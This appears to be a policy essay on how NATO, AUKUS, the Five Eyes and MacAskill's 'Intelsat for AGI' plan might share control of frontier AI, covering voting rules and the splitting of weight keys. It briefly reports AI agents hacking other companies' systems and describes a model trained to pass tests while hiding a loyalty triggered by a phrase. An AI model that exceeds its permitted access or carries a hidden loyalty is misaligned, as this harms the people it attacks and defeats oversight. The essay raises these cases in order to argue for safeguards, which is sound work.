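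European members and Canada have raised their national core defence spending by more than $139 billion since the summit of June 2025, according to NATO (2026). The increase alone is more than the $125 billion a year that Leicht's project would cost. Members also agreed in July 2026 to invest over $40 billion in defences against drones over five years. They can evidently find such sums when they agree on a threat, but each government spends most of the money itself, on equipment that it will own.

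Two NATO programmes support start-ups. One of them, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), chose 150 companies from 24 countries for its 2026 programme, according to NATO (2025). Each company in the 2027 intake will receive €100,000, and the best performers can get up to €300,000 more, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *NATO Defence Innovation Accelerator (DIANA) 2027 cohort*. If 150 companies all received the maximum, DIANA would spend €60 million. DIANA's board has one representative from each member state and reports to the Council, according to NATO.

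The NATO Innovation Fund is larger. It invests more than €1 billion of its backers' money in young technology companies, and in *Twenty-four NATO Allies. One mission* it reports having made over thirty investments. The 24 countries it lists as participants do not include the United States, France or Canada, the home countries of OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Still, the fund sets a useful precedent, because a quarter of NATO's members stayed out and the rest were able to go ahead.

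### What NATO does with AI now

NATO buys AI from companies. In 2025 it acquired the Maven Smart System from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. The software combines information from satellites, drones and other sources, and helps commanders follow a battle and choose targets. The Los Angeles Times' *Wary of Washington, Europe frets it will be left behind* reports that NATO signed after six months of negotiations. That is quick for an alliance, although the US armed forces already used an earlier version of the product.

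On 17 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it was giving NATO's core institutions access to its cybersecurity models. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs the alliance's networks and software, manages the arrangement. NATO gets access through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, who use the models to review code, investigate suspicious activity and test repairs. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and the total includes both users' input and the models' output.

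The number sounds enormous but represents little computing power by the standards of AI development. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each weight it uses. OpenAI does not publish the size of its models, so suppose that one uses 200 billion weights for each token:

300 × 10⁹ tokens × 2 × 200 × 10⁹ weights ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Training Grok 4 took about 4,000 times as much. If tokens cost an average of $3 per million, NATO's busiest month would have cost about $900,000. The true figures could easily be several times higher or lower, but NATO would still be a modest customer.

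NATO officials also talk like customers. Dylan Browne, the head of the NCIA, expects the experience to help NATO compare rival products and control costs, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. NATO also works with Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the Slovak company ESET, and its yearly spending on cyber defence has risen from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China*. None of these arrangements gives NATO the weights of a frontier model or a say in how a company trains one.

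### The Ankara summit

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, a week after Washington lifted its June export controls on Anthropic's best models. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European governments had been asking for access to Claude Mythos since April, but that at first only a few countries, including Britain, could test it. In a US government test, the model had found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours. Allies wanted to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems before an enemy did.

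By the time of the summit, access was improving. Anthropic planned to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and the EU already had an OpenAI cyber model, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. But Washington could still reverse this, so President Trump arrived with leverage that no ally could match.

The leaders hardly discussed this in public. In NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* they wrote that they were "developing" a shared cloud for their armed forces and "adopting powerful AI models". They probably do plan to build the cloud but use AI models developed by others. They did not address who would supply the models, or what a member should do if Washington cut off its access during a crisis.

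European governments are looking for alternatives outside NATO. Mistral and the German defence company Helsing agreed in 2025 to build AI into military systems together, and IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons* treats their partnership as a central part of this effort. The partnership could reduce dependence on American software for drones and aircraft, where a smaller specialised model will often do, but it is much less likely to produce a replacement for a model such as Mythos.

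### Two ways to share a powerful system

NATO has long shared military systems that most members could not build alone. A joint AI project could follow either of two very different models: NATO's surveillance aircraft or its nuclear arrangements.

In December 1978 a group of NATO members decided to buy 18 E-3A aircraft from Boeing. These are Airborne Warning and Control System (AWACS) planes, which carry a large rotating radar and direct other aircraft. The participating members own the fleet jointly, pay agreed shares and supply multinational crews, who fly from Geilenkirchen in Germany under NATO command. The United States paid about two fifths of the cost. Britain had chosen to develop its own radar aircraft, but cancelled the project in 1986 after years of technical trouble and bought the Boeing plane instead.

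Under nuclear sharing, by contrast, the United States keeps control. It stores an estimated 100 bombs at bases in Europe, and several allied air forces train to drop them. American troops guard the bombs, which will not work without American codes. All NATO members except France discuss nuclear policy in the Nuclear Planning Group, which dates from 1966. In a war the allies would expect Washington to consult them if there were time, but only the US president could authorize the use of an American bomb.

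| | AWACS | Nuclear sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the system | The participating members | The United States |
| Who operates it | Mixed crews under NATO command | American guards, with allied pilots in some cases |
| Who permits its use | The allies, by consensus | The US president, after consultation if possible |
| What the AI version would look like | Members hold a copy of the weights and run it in a shared data centre | The United States keeps the weights locked, even on servers in Europe, and can switch the model off |

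An AI project modelled on AWACS would need a site, secure data centres, cleared staff and an agreement on costs. It would also need a company willing to hand over a full copy of its weights. Boeing could sell NATO 18 aircraft without giving buyers the means to build more, but a copy of the weights is the whole product. Theft could also do more damage, because a spy in the shared data centre might steal the model itself rather than a manual, as at Geilenkirchen.

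For that reason, sharing the most capable AI would more likely resemble nuclear sharing. American companies already have the technology, and in June the US government showed that it considers some models too dangerous for foreigners to use freely. A locked model would let allies benefit while the United States kept the power to refuse its use. Encryption and secure chips would protect the model as codes and guards protect the bombs, although no one has yet protected a frontier model this way against a determined state for years.

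The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. The allies can accept having little control over the bombs because they hope never to use them, but they would use an AI model thousands of times a day to defend networks, plan supplies and analyse intelligence. Members couldn't consult Washington about each use, so they would need standing permissions, and their armed forces would soon depend on that access. Withdrawing it would then do far more damage than withdrawing a weapon that stays in a vault. Allies would have good reason to demand firmer guarantees than they have for the bombs, perhaps including a slightly older model that they owned outright. AWACS would be a suitable pattern for that older model.

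NATO once considered joint ownership of nuclear weapons too. In the early 1960s the United States proposed a Multilateral Force of 25 ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles, with crews drawn from several countries. The United States would have kept a veto over firing them. France was hostile, Britain was reluctant and the Soviet Union objected to any West German role. The Johnson administration let the plan drop in the mid-1960s, and the allies settled for consulting each other through the Nuclear Planning Group. Forethought's idea of dividing encrypted weights among the founders of an AI project has a similar purpose. It might work better, since control of encrypted weights is easier to share than control of a warship, but the political objections could well be the same.

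Neither arrangement would make NATO a developer. With AWACS, the members bought an aircraft that Boeing had designed and the US Air Force had flown since 1977, and the first one still took more than three years to arrive. The members also remained dependent on the United States, the largest partner, which pulled out of a plan to replace the fleet with six newer Boeing aircraft in July 2025. By November the other partners had given up the purchase.

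### AUKUS and the Five Eyes

A group smaller than NATO would find it easier to agree and to keep secrets. Australia, Britain and the United States formed AUKUS in 2021. Its first pillar will provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The second covers other advanced technologies, including AI, autonomous vehicles, quantum technology and cyber operations.

AUKUS members have already shared military AI on a small scale. At a trial in England in April 2023, the three countries flew drones and drove ground vehicles that worked together to find targets. They exchanged AI models and retrained some of them during flight. The trial is evidence that the three armed forces can share such software, but these were small models for recognising military vehicles, so it is weak evidence of whether they could train a frontier system. In 2024 the United States exempted much of its defence trade with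 Britain and Australia from export licences, but kept a list of technologies that still need one.

The submarine deal is more encouraging about trust. Before the United States agreed to share its naval reactor technology with Australia, it had shared it only with Britain, under the 1958 agreement. Australia will receive sealed reactors that need no refuelling during the submarine's life. A sealed reactor lets the buyer use the technology without fully learning how to make it, much as a locked AI model would. But Australia expects its first submarine in the early 2030s, about a decade after the announcement, which would be too slow for any AI project.

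The Five Eyes partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand grew out of an agreement on intercepted communications that the United States and Britain signed in March 1946. Congress ended most atomic cooperation with Britain five months later, but the intelligence agreement is still in force. It lasted partly because each side kept supplying things the other could not easily get. Britain and later the other partners had listening stations around the world, so the United States gained from sharing every year, whereas it needed little from British bomb scientists after the war.

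The best argument for building an AI project around them is that their agencies know how to vet one another's staff and protect one another's secrets. They also share an interest in the subject, and in 2026 they called for swift improvements in defences against AI-assisted attacks, as IBTimes UK reports. But the partnership has no joint budget or laboratory, and because the partners share so closely, a leak in one country can expose the others' secrets. When Edward Snowden, an American contractor, copied secret files in 2013, he took tens of thousands of British documents along with the American ones. A single careless or disloyal employee could similarly expose all five partners' most valuable model.

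A NATO project would be harder to secure because some members distrust one another and their ties with Russia and China vary. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019, after Turkey bought Russian air-defence missiles, even though Turkish companies were making parts for the plane. An AI project with 32 members would probably face a similar dispute eventually.

The smaller groups have more trust among their members but less scale. The United States accounts for nearly four fifths of the Five Eyes' combined economic output and an even larger share of their AI chips. Britain would bring strong researchers and government experts in testing models, while Canada and Australia have energy, land and minerals. These are useful but easier to replace than Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean memory. Despite their close ties, the partners have received no legal exemption,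 since the June order cut off British and Australian users along with everyone else.

### A frame for some of its members

NATO allows a few members to develop something together through a body that they fund and direct, under a charter approved by the Council. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain developed the Eurofighter combat aircraft this way. The governments set the requirements and hired companies from their own countries, and an intergovernmental AI developer might operate similarly. But development was slow. The aircraft first flew more than five years after the 1988 development contract and entered service only in 2003.

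A group led by the United States could use the same legal form for AI. It would inherit NATO's security rules and a ready set of military customers, and NATO members outside the group would not have to pay. Every NATO member would still have to approve the charter, however, and four of the nine founders that Forethought proposes (Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand) are not in NATO. Without them the group would lack much of the chip supply chain, but bringing them in by a separate agreement would make the NATO charter largely unnecessary.

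Middle powers can't use NATO to escape dependence on the United States, which could veto the charter. They would need their own treaty, as Leicht's plan assumes.

NATO is therefore a very plausible buyer of transformative AI but an unlikely developer of it. It would suit as the political framework for a military system that the United States and a few close allies had already agreed to build. It would be much less suitable for a general AGI project, because AGI would also affect hospitals, taxes and most people's jobs, and defence ministers have neither the mandate nor the experience to decide who should benefit from it.

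## Why would the United States share the project with its allies?

American companies already lead in AI, so a project that included the United States could begin at the frontier. Allies would have obvious reasons to join, but Washington's reasons for letting them in are harder to explain. The philosopher William MacAskill has made the most detailed attempt in Forethought's unfinished plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", though he expects many of the plan's details to be wrong.

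### The plan

MacAskill proposes nine founders: the Five Eyes countries, because they already share secrets, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, because they can influence the supply of advanced chips. He leaves out Taiwan, whose factories make most of those chips, because he hopes that China will eventually join. Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount in return for providing chip factories. MacAskill concedes that his founders do not represent most of the world's people, but he doubts that the United States would accept a broader group.

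He imagines the deal happening in steps. Campaigners in the United States would persuade the government to open talks, while a few other democracies agreed on a common position. Those democracies would then settle terms with Washington, and other countries could join later. Negotiating as a bloc would give the allies more influence, as it did for the Europeans in the Intelsat talks.

The project would pay its contractors to carry out training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. MacAskill wants the project to have a big enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments, and he thinks the extra computing power would attract the companies. Governments could help by commissioning power plants, relaxing planning rules and promising years ahead to buy large numbers of chips. All this would bring AGI sooner, which he would accept in exchange for more control over how it arrives.

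### What Washington would gain

MacAskill lists shared cost as the first benefit. The United States would pay for 52% of the shares and the other eight founders for 15% between them, and later investors could buy another 23%. The remaining 10% would go to countries that kept to the rules. But the planned training runs are so large that the United States would still pay a lot, since 52% of a run three times the usual size costs about one and a half times as much as an entire ordinary run.

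Whether the United States would want allied help depends on how much the project costs. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the growth rate that Abecassis and colleagues assume continues to 2030, a leading run will cost about $38 billion. The biggest American technology companies could pay that themselves, so the government would have no costs to share with allies. Allied money would matter if a run cost $1 trillion or more.

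MacAskill also expects a shared project to attract better staff. Foreign researchers might not want to help build AGI if the United States alone would control it, and some Americans might refuse to work for a purely national project, especially under a president they disliked. Both groups might also accept strict security more willingly if the project were shared. This is plausible, but most of these foreign researchers already work for American companies, and so far few seem to have made allied control a condition of staying. Sharing the project would therefore mainly help to keep staff from leaving later.

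A secure chip supply would be worth more. The founders could put the project first in the queue for advanced chips, encourage ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to expand, and make suppliers improve their cybersecurity. They could also agree not to supply countries that broke the project's rules. MacAskill thinks the suppliers would lose nothing, because total demand would rise so much. But the United States may be able to get many of the same promises without sharing control of AI, and it began trying to do so in 2026.

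The last benefit MacAskill lists is protection against abuse of power, since foreign partners could object if an American government tried to use AGI to entrench itself. That would benefit ordinary Americans, but the president negotiating the deal might see it as a disadvantage. Congress could disagree with the president, and a formal treaty would need the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

### What the allies could threaten

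Forethought also lists ways other countries might pressure Washington, though MacAskill admits that many look far-fetched today. The table's ratings are rough judgements of how likely allies would be to carry out each threat.

| Threat | Why it might work | What weakens it | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold chipmaking machines, memory or materials | American chip companies need Dutch, Japanese and South Korean suppliers | It works slowly, and these countries rely on American protection | Moderate if they act together, low for one alone |
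| Supply China instead | Washington fears a Chinese lead more than anything else in AI | Several of the allies fear China too | Very low |
| Forbid citizens to work on American projects | Many leading researchers are foreign | Few democracies would try, and researchers could change nationality | Very low |
| Close markets to American AI | American companies want foreign customers | Businesses would lose their best tools | Low for a ban, moderate for public contracts |
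| Build a rival project | It would give the allies an alternative | It would need American chips and about two years | Low |
| Buy chips and reserve them for a joint project | The chips would be useful even if talks failed | Washington can block the sale | Moderate |
| Attack data centres or go to war | It could stop a project outright | The United States guarantees most of these countries' security | Practically none from allies |

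Chips give the allies most of their bargaining power, but not as much as the plan suggests. The plan lists a threat to withhold GPUs, yet none of the eight allied founders makes Nvidia's processors. South Korea could withhold the memory that goes into them, and the Netherlands could withhold the machines needed for new chip factories. Including South Korea and Japan would make this group stronger than the one Leicht expects for his project without the United States, but those two founders would also find it hardest to quarrel with Washington.

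The threat to close markets also has a legal problem. The EU, not its members, decides trade policy, so Germany and the Netherlands could not shut out American AI products by themselves. They could still steer their own public contracts towards other suppliers. The plan treats the EU as a possible later member, but it would be more useful for this purpose if it joined from the start.

MacAskill replies that he expects countries to take much greater risks if they believe AGI is close and that whoever builds it could leave them powerless. He also thinks the threats needn't be very believable, because the allies would be asking for little and the United States would still take most decisions. The Intelsat talks support this second point, since the Europeans won useful concessions from a weak position.

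In his first reply, he doesn't account for how the allies' leverage would change over time. In its study of Intelsat, Forethought acknowledges that the United States would depend less on its allies once it had built its own chip industry or owned enough chips to develop AGI. American companies already own most of the leading AI chips. The allies may therefore have the most leverage now, when few of them are alarmed enough to use it, and may have lost much of it by the time more of them are.

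### Two beliefs about how fast AI will improve

The case for sharing also depends on whether American leaders think an "intelligence explosion" is a real possibility, and MacAskill describes both situations. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors much faster than people could.

If American leaders expect AI to matter only as much as electricity or the internet, they would judge a joint project mostly as an investment, and shared costs would be a large part of its appeal. Allies would have little reason to make extreme threats, because a country that adopted AI late could still catch up.

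If American leaders do expect an intelligence explosion, they might foresee algorithms improving so much in a single year that a developer could get the same result with one hundred-thousandth of the computing power. The economy might double every year, whereas today doubling takes more than twenty. Washington would give up far more to manage such a change safely, and frightened allies would be more willing to carry out their threats. MacAskill therefore thinks a deal is more likely in this case, although he expects American leaders to hold something closer to the more modest view. He suggests informing politicians about the possibility as one way to improve the odds.

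Leaders who expected an intelligence explosion would have more reason to cooperate, but they would also have far more to gain from winning alone, and MacAskill doesn't show that the first effect is larger. They might also fear that they would lose their lead during months of talks.

He has also become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable, as he writes in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan. He now gives more weight to the possibility that software improvements alone will cause only a modest acceleration, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI do what people intend.

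### What Washington did in 2026

American policy has so far favoured private companies, fast development and allies who supply parts. President Trump evidently agrees with MacAskill that AI is enormously important, but he does not share MacAskill's fear of it and has concluded that the United States must win. He told Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI was the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026), but he has dismissed some warnings about it as a "hoax" and a "scam" (BOL News, *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*).

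#### The accord with six companies

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on AI safety. It followed reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies' systems. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a committee of independent board members in charge of all this work. The heads of Microsoft and AMD also met Trump but did not sign.

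Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it. The companies choose their own auditors, and there is no common test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to keep meeting and to develop standards, which the government might later turn into law. The accord gives allied governments no role and creates no public project they could join.

The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. In official American documents from late 2026, "super intelligence", or "SI", usually means AI in general.

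#### Refusing to slow down

Several heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called in September for a more deliberate pace. Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He added in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

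MacAskill's plan aims to use an American lead to gain time for caution, an aim Trump rejects. Its larger training runs and American majority would suit a president who wants to win. An administration could perhaps adopt those parts and drop the allies' right to object.

#### Talking to China

Washington has been willing to discuss AI with its main rival. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But by 2 October Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to the headline of The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He is probably willing to exchange warnings but not to accept limits on American development.

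Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported afterwards that they wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and no autonomous AI in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account referred more vaguely to keeping AI under human control. Bessent also confirmed that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

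The talks have not covered building AI together. The chip restrictions are more relevant to the allies because they work only if the Netherlands and Japan also refuse to sell China their best chipmaking machines. Washington needs both countries to keep refusing, which gives them something to bargain with.

#### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative, is the nearest thing to an American AI alliance. It began with a small group in December 2025 and had at least twenty members by June 2026, when 35 countries signed a declaration on the opportunities of AI, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The members included seven of the nine countries MacAskill names as founders, all but Canada and New Zealand.

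On 15 November the United States signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration, with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agreed to share the task of protecting AI supply chains, and Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists five proposed working groups on subjects such as policy, supply chains and security. They also promised to guard more strictly against the theft or illegal transfer of sensitive AI technology, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*.

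Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were due to sign a week later, according to NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains*, but it is unclear whether they did. On 3 December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still referred to ten signatories, but it was describing the original signing. It also mentions a proposed $250 million fund whose financing is uncertain. The fund would cover 0.05% of Leicht's $500 billion project.

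Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, set out three aims for it in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank: to produce the best technology, to make American-led systems the global default, and to secure the supply chains behind them. Allies are useful to all three as suppliers and customers, but none of the aims requires giving them a vote on how American companies train or release a model.

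Members might at least expect reliable access in return. In January, Varghese (2026) wrote in *Pax Silica* that they would get preferred access to advanced chips and frontier AI. If they had this privilege, it did not protect them from the June cut-off.

Pax Silica could still develop into something larger. Its working groups will bring together officials from most of the countries MacAskill wants to include, and those officials could later discuss shared data centres or a common model. For now it weakens his case, because it lets Washington pursue a secure chip supply while keeping the AI under American control.

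### Starting from the companies that exist

If Washington decided to share, the project could have a frontier model on its first day, provided a leading company handed one over. Such a company already has paying customers, as well as the chips, researchers, unpublished methods and coding agents that Leicht's coalition would spend about $500 billion and two years trying to assemble.

MacAskill's design would require more catching up than this suggests. Half of the project's computing power would have to be in allied countries, partly to stop the United States from seizing all of it. American companies have most of their data centres at home, so the allied half would need new buildings, power and chips. This could take years, although the project could start in the United States in the meantime.

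#### By contract

A contract would disrupt the industry least. The company would keep its owners and managers and build models for the project, much as Boeing builds aircraft for governments. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the project would own the resulting models and could later give a company the right to sell them.

The companies might not agree. OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.4 trillion in autumn 2026, and investors would pay that only because they expect large profits from future models. A contract that gave those models to governments would have to compensate the investors or offer them a part of the project. MacAskill allows for this by letting companies worth more than $1 trillion buy non-voting shares. He also assumes that members would stop companies from training rival models outside the project, which would leave a reluctant company with few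 alternatives.

#### By public shareholding

Government stakes in AI companies have had unusual support in Washington. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Trump spoke favourably in June about making the public a partner in AI. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Altman was floating a plan in July for leading AI companies to give 5% of their shares to American public funds. A source told Reuters that month that Anthropic had held no such talks. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, opposed both stakes and nationalisation in September, but Trump said "I might" about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic in a later interview.

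He pointed to the chipmaker Intel. In 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the company and got no seat on its board. A similar stake in OpenAI would give taxpayers some of the profit but no control over training or release. Buying half of OpenAI to gain control would cost $700 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. That is more than Leicht's entire project would cost, and Washington would own half of only one company among several close rivals.

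A "golden share", which lets a government block certain decisions without owning much of the company, might be more practical. An AI version could give a group of governments a joint veto over the release of a model. The United States has a golden share in US Steel, but that deal is a discouraging precedent for allies, because the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel and only the US government got a veto.

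#### By takeover

The government could also take over a company outright. It would gain control of the weights, the staff and the secrets at once, but the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners, and researchers could resign. MacAskill worries that some researchers would refuse to work for a government project, and this concern applies most strongly to a takeover. Officials are divided even over taking small stakes in companies, so a takeover looks unlikely outside an emergency such as a war or a serious AI accident.

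Under any of the three methods, a project built on one American company could also soon fall behind the others, because several are close to the frontier. To avoid this, the project would have to hire or absorb several companies, or prevent the others from continuing their work.

### Why share a lead?

The most serious objection to the plan is that a government expecting to win alone has little reason to accept partners. The allies would bring some money, staff and suppliers. In exchange, the United States could no longer decide alone on the few matters it would probably care about most, such as when to release a system more capable than any person.

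Forethought gives Intelsat as an example of a leader choosing to share. The United States could have built the satellite network alone, but it shared the project to gain influence abroad that a purely American network would not have brought.

But Washington also expected its lead in satellites to shrink, which may not be true of AI. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would be less willing to give up later influence for early control if its dominance were growing. Its dominance probably would grow in an intelligence explosion, because a small lead could widen every month. The Intelsat bargain therefore makes least sense for Washington in an intelligence explosion, which is when MacAskill thinks a deal is most likely.

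His draft treaty also provides for new terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. In 1964 the allies could expect to be stronger when talks reopened, but after AGI they might be much weaker, so they would have good reason to insist on their main protections from the start.

The desire for influence abroad does carry over to AI. Helberg's aim of making American systems the global default resembles the hopes behind Intelsat. But American companies can already sell AI to most of the world without giving anyone a share in it. That could change if countries stopped trusting American suppliers, and the June cut-off gave them a reason to. Washington would then have to offer more than access to keep its customers, such as some say in the project.

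MacAskill wants a worked-out version of his plan to be ready in case some event suddenly changes what leaders will accept. He doesn't claim that current politics favours it. The hacking by AI agents in 2026 was a modest test of whether an event could cause such a change, and it led the US government to a voluntary agreement with American companies.

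## How would the member states share control?

An ally that joined an American-led project would want to know which decisions it could influence, and what it could do if the United States broke its promises. The members would have to decide what to train, what values to give the model, when to release it, whether armed forces could use it, and who would get the profit. The rules in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" are specific enough to test with numbers, and testing them shows serious gaps.

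### What the allies could vote on

Forethought's draft treaty requires two thirds of the votes for nine kinds of major decision. These include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting the model's values, deploying a model, releasing its weights, and amending the treaty. The United States could make almost every other decision alone, including what to train.

The allies would have some indirect influence over training, because the project's "responsible scaling policy" also needs two thirds of the votes. This policy sets out the safeguards a developer needs before it moves on to more capable models. A strict policy could stop a dangerous training run, but it could not make the project train a model that the allies wanted and the United States did not.

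The list doesn't include military use. The vote on when to deploy a model might cover it, but a model deployed to protect computer networks could also help to attack them. It is unclear whether that new use would need a new vote. The founders would probably disagree about this, since Japan's constitution renounces war and the German parliament must approve armed missions abroad. The simplest remedy would be to treat each new kind of military use as a separate deployment that needs its own vote.

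The draft also does not settle who decides whether a question is major. If that is an ordinary decision, the United States could make it alone.

### Counting to two thirds

Votes are allocated according to equity, but companies and individuals can't vote. The United States gets 52%, the other eight founders together get 15%, later buyers get 23%, and countries "in good standing" get 10%. Countries are in good standing if they keep to the project's limits on training and don't attack its members.

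The American share of the votes therefore depends on who owns the rest of the equity. In the table, each 1% of the equity carries either one vote or none.

| Equity that carries votes | Total votes | US share of votes (%) | Extra votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0 | 14.7 |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8 | 8.0 |
| All except the 23% for later buyers | 77 | 67.5 | None |
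| Only the founders' 67% | 67 | 77.6 | None |

If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes and could take major decisions alone. To prevent this, states would only have to buy slightly more than one of the 23 points, which would bring the American share below two thirds. But the project would sell those shares in stages, and nobody would own them until the first sale, so the United States would start with at least 67.5% of the votes. During that period it could choose the company, set the first limits on the model's values and amend the treaty.

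The 10% for countries in good standing may not carry votes. Forethought includes influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, and many of these countries would not be members. If their shares carry no votes, the United States could act alone until other states had bought more than 11 of the 23 points.

Even if every share carried a vote, the allied founders would have little protection, because their 15 votes could not block a decision on their own. If China joined, as MacAskill hopes, and bought 15 points, it and the United States would together have 67 votes, enough to overrule all the other founders.

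#### Consent by founders

MacAskill's summary of the plan includes a second test, consent by six of the nine founders, that would solve most of these problems. His draft treaty omits this test and requires only a two-thirds vote. The omission may be an oversight in an unfinished note, but it removes the only rule that would always require the United States to have allied support.

Under the test, the Five Eyes countries would be one short of the six founders needed for a major decision. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could block one if they voted together. The United States would still have a veto, because no proposal could get two thirds of the votes without it. But it would look for the five other founders that were easiest to persuade, and New Zealand's consent would count as much as Japan's.

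Drafters could also correct the share count. The summary gives the United States 52% of the votes, whereas the treaty gives it 52% of the equity, and these are the same only if every share votes. Setting the American vote at 52% would remove the difference. Requiring 66.7 votes regardless of how many shares could vote would be too strict, because if only the founders could vote at the start, they would have 67 votes between them and almost any one of them could block a decision. A count of founders is more stable because selling shares doesn't change it.

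Smaller founders might also lack a seat where members discuss these decisions. Forethought would give seats on the board of governors to countries with more than 1% of the investment, but it doesn't specify how the eight allies would divide their 15%. If they split it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2%. The Netherlands, which makes the machines for printing advanced chips, would have about 1% and might only just qualify.

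### The model's values

Developers write a document, often called a constitution or model spec, that describes how they want a model to behave, and then train the model to follow it. Under Forethought's treaty, the members would vote only on constraints that this document must meet, such as a ban on making the AI loyal to any single country or person. The contractor would presumably write the rest.

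This is a sensible division of labour, because governments could spend years arguing over a complete text. Members' laws already conflict on what people may say. Germany bans the display of Nazi symbols in most settings, while the American constitution protects it. National versions of the model, like those Tan and colleagues propose in their "Airbus for AI", could deal with many such differences. A few rules would have to be the same in every version, such as those on whether the model would help one member spy on another, or obey a head of government who gave an illegal order.

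The allies could agree on a text and still not know whether the trained model followed it. Somebody could train a model to behave well in tests but favour one country when given a particular phrase. The allies' experts would need to see the training data and records and test the finished weights themselves. Testing might still miss a well-hidden loyalty, so the allies would also need people inside the company during training.

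### Profit and access

Members would share the profit in proportion to their investment. If the project made $100 billion in a year and paid it all out, the United States would get $52 billion, the other founders $15 billion and the later buyers $23 billion. Countries in good standing would get $10 billion, half of it divided equally among them and half according to population. With about 190 countries, that would be roughly $26 million for each country plus 60 cents per person. This would help a small island state but hardly matter to India.

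For most countries, access would be worth more than these payments. Members could buy advanced chips. Non-members in good standing could pay to use the models the project opened to them, and could trade in products developed with AI. They would also get a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty, and a "fair share" of newly valuable resources, though the draft does not define "fair share". Countries that lost their good standing would lose all of this and be shut out of AI-related trade.

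One of the nine major decisions is whether a country is in good standing. If the United States could make those decisions alone, it could cut a country off from AI as it did in June 2026, but this time with the authority of a treaty.

### Keys, switches and data centres

Votes would not stop a member from taking the model. Forethought worries most that the United States might seize the project's data centres once they had produced AGI. It proposes three technical safeguards: splitting control of the weights, letting the founders shut down the data centres, and spreading the data centres over several countries.

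#### Splitting the key

Encrypted weights are useless without a secret number called a key, which the project would divide among the nine founders so that any six could rebuild it. A footnote in Forethought's newsletter edition suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard method for doing this.

A small version with three countries, any two of which can recover the key, shows how the method works.

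1. Suppose the key is 12. The project picks another number at random, say 5, and draws the line y = 12 + 5x. The key is the height of the line at x = 0.
2. Each country gets one point on the line. Australia gets the height at x = 1, which is 17. Britain gets 22, the height at x = 2, and Canada gets 27, the height at x = 3.
3. If Australia and Canada combine their points, they see that the line rises by 10 over two steps, or 5 per step. One step back from Australia's point, the height is 17 − 5 = 12, which is the key.
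4. Australia alone can't find the key, because lines of every slope pass through its single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a lone point reveals nothing at all.

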